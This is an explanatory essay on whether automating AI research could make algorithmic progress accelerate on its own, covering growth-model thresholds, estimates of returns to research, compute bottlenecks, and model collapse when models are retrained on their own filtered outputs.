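In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced newer estimates of r in two ways. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared it with existing estimates of efficiency growth. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models (90% credible interval 1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields both include values below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

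The other method used OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers between 2022 and 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, gives growth in effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96, so two reasonable measures of effort put language models on opposite sides of the threshold.

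These estimates also assume that compute for experiments grows with labour. If compute stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would cut every estimate to a third of its value, which would put them all below 1.

Some errors in the estimates probably make r look too low. OpenAI's staff did not invent everything OpenAI uses. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than AI companies' have, so counting them would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds.

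Other errors make it look too high. AI companies bought far more compute during the years the estimates cover, and some of the progress researchers credit to algorithms may have depended on it. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If a laboratory stopped growing its compute, its algorithms might improve more slowly than the historical record suggests.

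It is also hard to know how much weight to give researchers' ability relative to their number. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve very little. If one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones can't, gains in capability matter more than the model assumes. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would plausibly have grown much more slowly, and r would be lower.

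Economists developed the Jones equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, the research workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, so in the equation enough of them could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes, whereas real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

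Even an exact value of r would not determine how quickly progress accelerates, because the length of each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

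GATE's default exponents are 0.4 and 0.32, which give an r of 1.25, fairly close to the 1.39 that Chan and colleagues' figures imply. But with these exponents, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last. From the same starting point, a tenfold speedup would take more than six years and require efficiency to improve about three-trillionfold, which may well be impossible.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated any work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are too limited to estimate the exponents separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable. If it is, there is some evidence that a fully automated research loop would accelerate, but much less evidence about how fast.

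### When people still do part of the work

The analysis so far assumes that AI does all the research. To cover today's mixture of people and AI, Cunningham and colleagues add capability to the loop as a separate step. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort, which also includes people and compute for experiments.

Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. Call the resulting percentage rise in capability c, and call the percentage rise in research effort from each 1% of capability e. Research effort then rises by e × c percent, which raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ × e × c percent. Meanwhile, ideas have become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. Growth speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss, or

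r × e × c > 1

The earlier condition is the special case of full automation and L = KA. A 1% rise in efficiency then brings a 1% rise in research effort, so e × c is 1 and r alone has to exceed 1.

To put numbers on e and c, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI. Percentage changes in an ECI score aren't meaningful, so they use the exponential of the score. Then e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale).

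They set r at 1 because efficiency, staff numbers and compute for experiments had all been growing roughly threefold a year. They set c at 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' ECI scores to the logarithm of their training compute. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 ECI points, if better algorithms raise capability the same way more compute does.

The condition is then e > 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

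No one has measured e directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in their productivity in a survey that Anthropic published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, or 0.087 on the logarithmic scale. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, which would put the loop a little over halfway to the threshold.

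Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent assessment.

### How sensitive the verdict is

In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". The table shows how the product changes with the return to research and with the productivity gain over the same 16 points. The two lower gains are the ends of the range technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey.

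| Return to research (r) | 1.4-fold gain | Twofold gain | Fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 1.07 |

If r is 1, the productivity gain would have to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold. A fourfold gain would be enough if r were about 1.8, which is below the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. So the conclusion could be wrong even if the productivity figure is right.

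The growth of algorithmic efficiency is one reason r might be so high. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year, which covers all kinds of algorithmic improvement, not only pre-training. If research effort still triples every year, Ho's figure raises r to 2.1 and the product to 1.18.

This reversal is doubtful, however, because the tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with c = 6.5. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Together with a tenfold gain in efficiency, that should have raised the best ECI score by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by only about 14. To fit the actual rise, c would have to be about 3.7, and the product would fall back to 0.67. This check is rough too, since there is little public data on training compute after 2024.

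By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Even if it is accurate, it applies only to engineers' work, and research also needs compute for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, quadrupling its productivity raises total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, which makes the product 0.19.

A more serious weakness is that 9% is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the effect of the next point. That effect has probably been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 15%, and the loop would now be at the threshold. This is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the 9% average.

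Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate e, which is to multiply the AI labour that one ECI point is worth by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that one point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI labour, but companies don't publish the spending share. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, the condition would hold only if that share were at least half the budget using the 30% figure, or practically all of it using the 15% figure.

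That share is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not give the starting level. By this method, e depends on how a company spends its money as well as how good its models are.

The rise in spending also affects r. Running many more AI researchers means research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, so r would be below 1 unless algorithmic efficiency is also growing faster. Someone who raises e to reflect the new agents but leaves r unchanged is ignoring the extra research effort needed to get their benefits.

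### Several research sectors and reinvested income

A single equation for A leaves out progress in other sectors. For example, better AI can help design better chips, which speed up AI research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. They find that growth accelerates if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if the feedback within each sector is too weak to do so alone.

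In a made-up example with two sectors, software and chips, a 1% improvement in either technology speeds up further work on that technology by 0.8%. Each sector is subcritical by itself, because the speedup has to exceed 1% for progress to accelerate. But a 1% improvement in either technology also speeds up work on the other by 0.3%. If both improve by 1%, work on each speeds up by 1.1%, so both accelerate.

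The links have to run in both directions. Each sector falls short of the threshold by 0.2, and the pair accelerates if the product of the two links is greater than the product of the two shortfalls. Here it is, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If chips helped software but software didn't help chips, the product of the links would be zero, and the boost to software would fade. With more sectors, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of links exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is like Yudkowsky's multiplication factor for the whole network.

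Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to the efficiency of training and running models. More capable models could find cheaper ways to run AI, which would allow more automated researchers to work on training. In principle, this could make a loop self-sustaining when training research alone would not. They suspect the effect is currently weak, because when METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

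Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Up to this point, compute has been a fixed outside input. Once AI's earnings pay for new chips, compute becomes part of the loop and the threshold is easier to reach.

The earlier figures indicate how much easier reinvestment makes the condition to meet. If the research loop contributes 0.56, reinvestment has to contribute the other 0.44. With r at 1 and compute at two thirds of research spending, Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition for this case implies that a company's reinvested income would have to rise by about 4% for each additional ECI point, or by about 7.5% if the research loop contributes only 0.19.

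Leading AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, which at the recent pace of progress is around 8% per ECI point. That would be enough to cross the threshold, but it is an unreliable measure of how much more compute a better model would pay for, because much of the growth presumably came from new customers finding uses for existing models. Investors also pay for most of the companies' spending, and chips would become more expensive if every company bought more at once. Still, the comparison shows that a loop could be below the threshold with fixed compute and above it when revenue pays for more compute. Such a loop would be slower, since chip factories and data centres take years to build.

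In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't forecast when an explosion might happen. Ord's objection to the infinity applies here too. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this outcome if their automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

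## Whether that condition picks out a level of model capability

The terms in the condition r × e × c > 1 measure how strongly one quantity responds to another, so the condition does not specify a level of model capability. Forecasters still tend to describe the threshold as something a model can do, such as write all of a company's software. They could be right if the strength of those responses depends mainly on the model rather than on the organisation around it.

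### A threshold that belongs to the system

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the threshold belongs to the whole research system, which includes the models, the researchers, the chips and the procedures for testing and deploying a new model. He describes the system with four quantities:

- The gain, a, is how strongly a rise in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
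- The closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to benefit the next model.
- The hardening, σ (sigma), is how quickly further improvement gets more difficult as capability rises.
- The delay, τ (tau), is the time an improvement takes to come back as higher research productivity.

Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if χa/σ is greater than 1.

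Burtsev measures capability on a scale from 0, for today's systems, to 1, the point at which the current approach to research can yield no further progress. Suppose a = 3 and σ = 2. A rise of 0.01 on this scale would then raise research productivity by up to 3% through better AI help, but make further progress 2% harder. If a company realizes half of the possible gain, its productivity rises by 1.5%, so the ratio of productivity gain to added difficulty is 0.75 and the company is subcritical. Another company could use the same model but realize 80% of the gain, in which case its productivity rises by 2.4%, the ratio is 1.2, and it is supercritical.

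High closure does not require autonomy. A company whose engineers quickly check and adopt good AI work can have high closure with people involved at every step, while an autonomous agent whose code keeps failing its tests has low closure. Burtsev concludes that the transition "need not occur at any particular level of model capability". (He also finds that organisations that share improvements can be supercritical together when each is subcritical alone.)

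His ratio is closely related to the return to research, r. The two are equal if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, as in the Jones model with L = KA, because χa then corresponds to λ and σ to β.

The ratio does not determine the speed of progress. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress is weak evidence that a system has crossed the threshold. A system that has crossed it may also show little sign of it. Suppose the second company, with a ratio of 1.2, has a delay of half a year and progresses slowly enough to take 24 years to cover the whole scale. By Burtsev's equations, a small lead over the expected path would take about 44 years to double. Faster research would shorten that time, but never to less than about 1.9 years, because every improvement would still take half a year to feed back.

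Burtsev has no measurements of a, χ or σ, and chose his values to illustrate different outcomes. His argument shows that the threshold could depend heavily on the organisation, but not how much real organisations differ.

### Milestones that stand in for the threshold

The alternative is to choose a capability milestone as the threshold. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

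His best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. In his best-guess scenario, closing the gap took about 12 years with human investment alone. With AI automating part of the work along the way, it took about five years, and the median across his simulations was about three.

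In this model, the feedback strengthens gradually as the automated share rises, with no jump at 20%. Davidson called that starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for it, and 50% was too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. Spending on chips can also rise in the model, so the acceleration isn't self-sustaining in the sense used here.

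Even this milestone depends on compute as well as the model. A task counts as automated only if there is enough compute to run the copies of the AI needed to replace everyone doing it. A country with few chips could therefore have the same model but a much lower share of tasks automated.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses a milestone closer to the research loop, the "automated coder". AI reaches it when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is Cotra's "parity", applied to coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach this milestone and later ones, up to superintelligence. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group had lowered its estimate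 of how much AI research would speed up before that point.

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that he thinks an automated coder needs. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), he cut his median estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Models are still far from a one-year horizon. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolated the trend in 80% horizons for models up to Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 125 days, and got a one-month horizon in February 2029, about eight doublings after April 2026. Going from one month to one year takes another 3.6 doublings, which puts the one-year horizon in spring 2030. A three-year horizon would follow around six months later.

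Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is much earlier, in mid-2028. He thinks the horizon currently doubles every four months. That rate allows only about seven doublings by then, so his forecast relies on each doubling taking less time than the last. Lifland's median is mid-2030.

Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one moves the forecast by only about six months, so the exact requirement matters fairly little for predicting dates. It matters more if the requirement is meant as a capability threshold. The requirement fell by a factor of three after one impressive model, so it is a judgement. Nobody can currently test it, because a working year is about 125 times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably.

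*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests that progress might start speeding up substantially at time horizons of about one month. This speed-up is a different milestone from the automated coder, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict. But the time horizons someone could use as a proxy for the acceleration threshold differ by a factor of 12, or 36 if Kokotajlo's earlier requirement is included.

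In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update with forecasting methods based on revenue and on "uplift", the productivity people gain from using AI. Uplift is closer to the input the growth models require, since the change in uplift from one model to the next is part of e.

### How fast capability has to rise

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces the milestone with a rate. He divides AI research into tasks and defines capability as the share of them that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much of that work a unit of compute produces.

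Progress accelerates in the long run only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can do, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. When capability improves alone, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all and the company has no more AI labour than before.

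In Tadepalli's model, the share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly.

He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly it shrinks. He assumes that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He then uses human completion times for 96 METR tasks to work out how research is spread across short and long tasks. In his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were doing half the work, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

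Only part of this would continue with fixed compute, since Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software. Even so, he finds that capability has been rising 3.45 times as fast as the condition requires. Efficiency has been rising only 1.07 times as fast as required. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

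The capability estimate is less certain than the figure 3.45 implies. METR chose its tasks to test models, and they are not a sample of the work done by an AI company's staff. Under Tadepalli's range for the spread of task lengths, a doubling automates between 30% and 73% of the remaining work. Length may also be the wrong way to order the tasks. Deciding which experiment to run can take an hour, but a model with a longer horizon might not do it much better.

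His condition also concerns the long run, so it does not determine the share of tasks at which acceleration would begin. The level does matter for that starting point.

### When a level does exist

Burtsev's simulations contain capability thresholds because he fixes everything except the model. As capability x rises, closure rises from 0.5 today towards 1, and hardening rises as σ = 2/(1 − x). The table shows the value of x at which progress accelerates for four values of the gain. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5, purely for illustration, and his model takes 24 years to reach that level without feedback.

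| Gain (a) | Ratio today | Where the ratio is above 1 | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | Nowhere | 21.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | x = 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | x = 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 3.75 | x = 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 |

With a gain of 3, the minimum capability for acceleration is 0.11. With a gain of 6, today's systems are already above the minimum. With a gain of 0.5, no model is capable enough, although feedback still brings AGI forward by nearly three years.

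So a capability threshold exists only for a given set of tools, people and compute, and for some sets there is no threshold. Anyone asking how capable a model must be to start a self-sustaining loop has to specify the setting and the resources available.

This reconciliation requires feedback to get stronger as models improve, which Cunningham and colleagues think is likely. But better models could weaken feedback for a while. Burtsev points out that human review and experimental capacity can become bottlenecks as the volume of research grows. If a better model writes code ten times faster than a company's staff can check it, closure falls. The company could cross the threshold with one model, then drop below it with the next and stay there until it changes how it reviews code.

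Tools can also change what a model is able to do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems with moderately sophisticated scaffolds have completed software tasks that would take people months to years, when the results were easy to check. A threshold stated as a time horizon would therefore depend on the scaffold and on how easy the results are to check.

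Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones drive the loop, and a general score such as the ECI doesn't measure them separately. Two models with the same ECI score could differ a lot in how well they optimise training code, so even within one company an ECI threshold would be approximate. For the same reason, progress in algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's usefulness elsewhere.

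### What can end the acceleration

A loop that crosses the threshold can fall back below it. If hardening rises as 2/(1 − x) in the earlier example of the company with a gain of 3 and a closure of 0.8, the company's ratio is 1.2 × (1 − x), which starts at 1.2 and drops to 1 at about x = 0.17. Progress accelerates over the first sixth of the scale and slows after that.

But the company keeps what it gained. In the second row of the table, acceleration ends at x = 0.30, well before AGI, but AGI still arrives 11 years sooner than it would without feedback. A new discovery could also restart the process. If a better architecture moved the end of the scale from 1 to 1.5, the company with a closure of 0.8 would go on accelerating until about x = 0.67. Burtsev suggests that several such episodes could occur, each ending when researchers exhaust the latest approach.

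Acceleration can also end because AI helps with only some of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give this as one of two causes of growth spurts, the other being algorithms that are already close to a ceiling. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. If AI makes its half twice as efficient, the total falls to 75. At ten times the total is 55, and at a thousand times it is just over 50. Even if AI's half improves at an accelerating rate throughout, overall efficiency can't more than double.

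Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Checking a new architecture takes far more resources. An early acceleration could therefore come from the kind of work that runs out, and it would continue only if AI also became good at the other kinds.

Fixed training compute might also limit progress, because methods such as the transformer help much less in small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, and progress then stops until the company buys more chips. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in runs of the size those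 chips allow.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

The most disputed limit is compute for experiments. AI could supply a company with millions of extra researchers, but they would all have to share the same chips to test their ideas. They might get round this by designing better experiments and choosing more carefully which to run. If they can't, the availability of chips will determine how fast research proceeds.

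Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a large increase in one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits total output.

The effect of adding researchers depends heavily on the elasticity. If labour and compute carry equal weight in research, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips, its total research effort rises about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

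Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, one per company per year. Over this period, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. If the companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, that would suggest compute and staff are substitutes.

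The first specification suggests this. Its estimated elasticity is 2.58, so the condition for an intelligence explosion is the familiar r > 1.

Whitfill and Wu's second specification replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity under this specification is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion with fixed compute would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without help from AI.

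It is hard to choose between the two results. The first uses better data, but if its specification were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. The estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

Neither result is very reliable. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The assumption is especially a problem for the second specification, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data.

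The first result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the estimates as qualitatively similar, but the first implies substitutes and the second implies complements, though 0.89 is only about one standard error below the dividing line of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't help settle the matter, because his model uses compute only to run AI researchers and leaves out shortages of experimental compute.

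If the second specification is right, there is probably no level of capability at which progress keeps accelerating on fixed compute. The one way around this limit is to learn more from small experiments. A company that can predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. A one-off gain of this kind would only postpone the bottleneck. But if each new model were better than the last at predicting large results from small ones, the supply of useful experiments could keep growing without new chips.

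## Models retrained on their own outputs

In the growth models, research speeds up or slows down but never makes the system worse. A model retrained on its own outputs can get worse, because its mistakes in one round become training data for the next. The retraining loop therefore has a more literal threshold, which separates decline from improvement.

### How model collapse works

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls this decay "model collapse". In its simplest form, it results from random sampling alone. Suppose a model uses a rare word once in every 1,000 words on average. If it writes 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If the word is missing, a new model trained only on that text can't learn it, so neither that model nor its successors will use it. Other rare words disappear in the same way,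 then less rare ones, and after enough rounds only one word is left.

Neural networks add two further kinds of error. A network may be unable to represent the original data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit the network allows. Each generation inherits the errors of the previous ones and adds its own.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with OPT-125m, a small open-weight model from Meta with 125 million parameters, or weights. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. Training on Wikipedia text reduced it from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations still learned part of the task, but did worse than the first. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth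 generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Sampling alone probably doesn't explain such fast decay. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, in simple cases, the number of rounds before a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data, so common words should last a very long time. But Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and tends to leave out rare ones however much text the model writes. A loop that samples more freely would probably decay more slowly.

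### Keeping the original data

The early experiments mostly discarded the old data in each round, which a sensible developer would not do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when new stories replaced old ones, but at every model size it stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

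They explain the difference with a simpler model, linear regression. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every round adds one unit of error, so the error reaches n units after n rounds. If the data accumulate, the nth generation's output is 1/n of the total and adds at most 1/n² units. The total error is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 however long the loop runs.

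Keeping the data does not fully prevent the decline, since image models in the same experiments still got slowly worse. More importantly, a limit on the error only stops the loop from decaying and does not make the model improve. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these small models were protected by data from outside the loop, which did not have to be human writing.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause a milder form of collapse, in which larger training sets stop improving the model. Its proof is for regression. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested single, large training runs and found that synthetic data that rephrased existing text often helped, while textbook-style text written from scratch often hurt, even when mixed with a lot of natural text.

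It isn't clear whether more capable models are safer from collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models can make collapse worse, though models large enough to fit their training data exactly may suffer less. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the loop remains stable if the initial model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. The accuracy requirement is a kind of capability threshold, but meeting it only protects against decay, and only while the share of real data stays high.

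### What a verifier adds

According to the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. That claim is too strong if the data is filtered before training.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted answers are right. The table shows results for other verifiers that also accept 90% of right answers. Its last column gives the accuracy the model needs for more than half of the accepted answers to be right.

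| Wrong answers accepted | Kept answers that are right, starting from 30% | Accuracy needed for a mostly right kept set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 20% | 66% | 18% |
| 5% | 89% | 5% |
| 1% | 97% | 1% |

A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate doesn't increase the share of right answers in the training set, however strict it is. With a good verifier, even a model that is nearly always wrong can produce a training set of mostly right answers. Improving the verifier can easily help more than improving the model. In the example, raising the model's accuracy from 30% to 40% would increase the share of right answers from 66% to 75%, while cutting the verifier's acceptance of wrong answers from 20% to 5% would increase it to 89%.

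Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved that this can produce a sharp threshold. If φ is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and ψ is the share of wrong ones, the model's error rate has to be below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

In the example, the maximum error rate p* is 0.82, so a model that is wrong 70% of the time is good enough. For the yes-or-no questions in the proof, the condition requires most of the kept answers to be right. With unlimited data, the new model then becomes perfectly accurate. If the original model's error rate is above p*, the new model learns the exact opposite of the right answers.

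Retraining can tolerate more errors on real tasks because wrong answers usually differ from one another. Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices (numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space), and about 20% of its answers were accurate to within 1%. Retraining it on 10 million unfiltered answers made it worse. But filtering the answers with a verifier that accepted every right answer and about half of the wrong ones was enough to improve on the original model, even though only about a third of the kept answers were right.

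The same experiment showed a large gap between generating good answers and recognising them. When the model proposed 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time.

Using a stronger model as the verifier does not necessarily help. Feng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise news articles. When a Llama-3 model that wrote better summaries selected the summaries for retraining, the result was about as good as with random selection. Llama-2's own selections worked better, partly because it could choose from articles that were not in its original training set. Selecting summaries by comparing them with human-written ones worked best. This beat training on the human-written summaries themselves, but it still requires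 having them.

### When the verifier is wrong in the same way every time

If the verifier's mistakes in the example were independent from round to round, and each new model exactly reproduced the kept answers, accuracy would rise from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 98%. If the verifier instead accepts the same wrong answers every time, the only wrong answers left after the first round are ones it accepts. Later rounds then remove none of them, and accuracy stays at 66%.

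Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a similar result for linear regression. With enough data in each round, the retrained model converges on the verifier's estimate of the truth, which is correct if the verifier is perfect. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model improves at first, then levels off and may get worse. A badly biased verifier makes the model worse than it was at the start.

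In their experiment with handwritten digits, they trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its best score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier had trained on the 59,500 images the generator never saw, so the loop mostly transferred knowledge from the verifier to the generator.

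Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with SmolLM2-135M, an open-weight language model with 135 million parameters, on news summaries. With filtering, the model's score improved in the early rounds and had levelled off by the end of the 15 rounds. Without filtering, the score stayed close to where it started.

### How competent the model must be to begin

The self-taught reasoner, or STaR, is a retraining loop for problems that take several steps. Zelikman and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It works as follows:

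1. The model receives questions with known answers and writes out its reasoning and a final answer for each.
2. The procedure keeps the reasoning that led to the right final answer and throws away the rest.
3. The model trains on what was kept, and the cycle repeats.

The original version also gave the model the right answer as a hint when it failed. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, left out the hints and asked how good the model has to be for the first round to work. In their framework, the model must beat random guessing at every reasoning step but one, where matching it is enough.

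A problem with two steps and two options at each step shows why. Suppose the model picks the right option 60% of the time at each step, and two wrong choices cancel out to give the right answer. It gets both steps right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so 52% of its final answers are right. Of those, 36/52, or 69%, have correct reasoning. Training on them raises the accuracy of each step from 60% to 69%. The next three rounds raise it to 84%, 96% and 99.8%.

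If the model is right 60% of the time at one step and only guesses at the other, 60% of its correct final answers come from correct reasoning. Training on those answers raises the guessed step to 60% accuracy, and the loop starts. If the model guesses at both steps, its correct final answers come equally often from correct reasoning and from mistakes that cancel out, so training on them changes nothing. The same is true of longer problems with two or more guessed steps.

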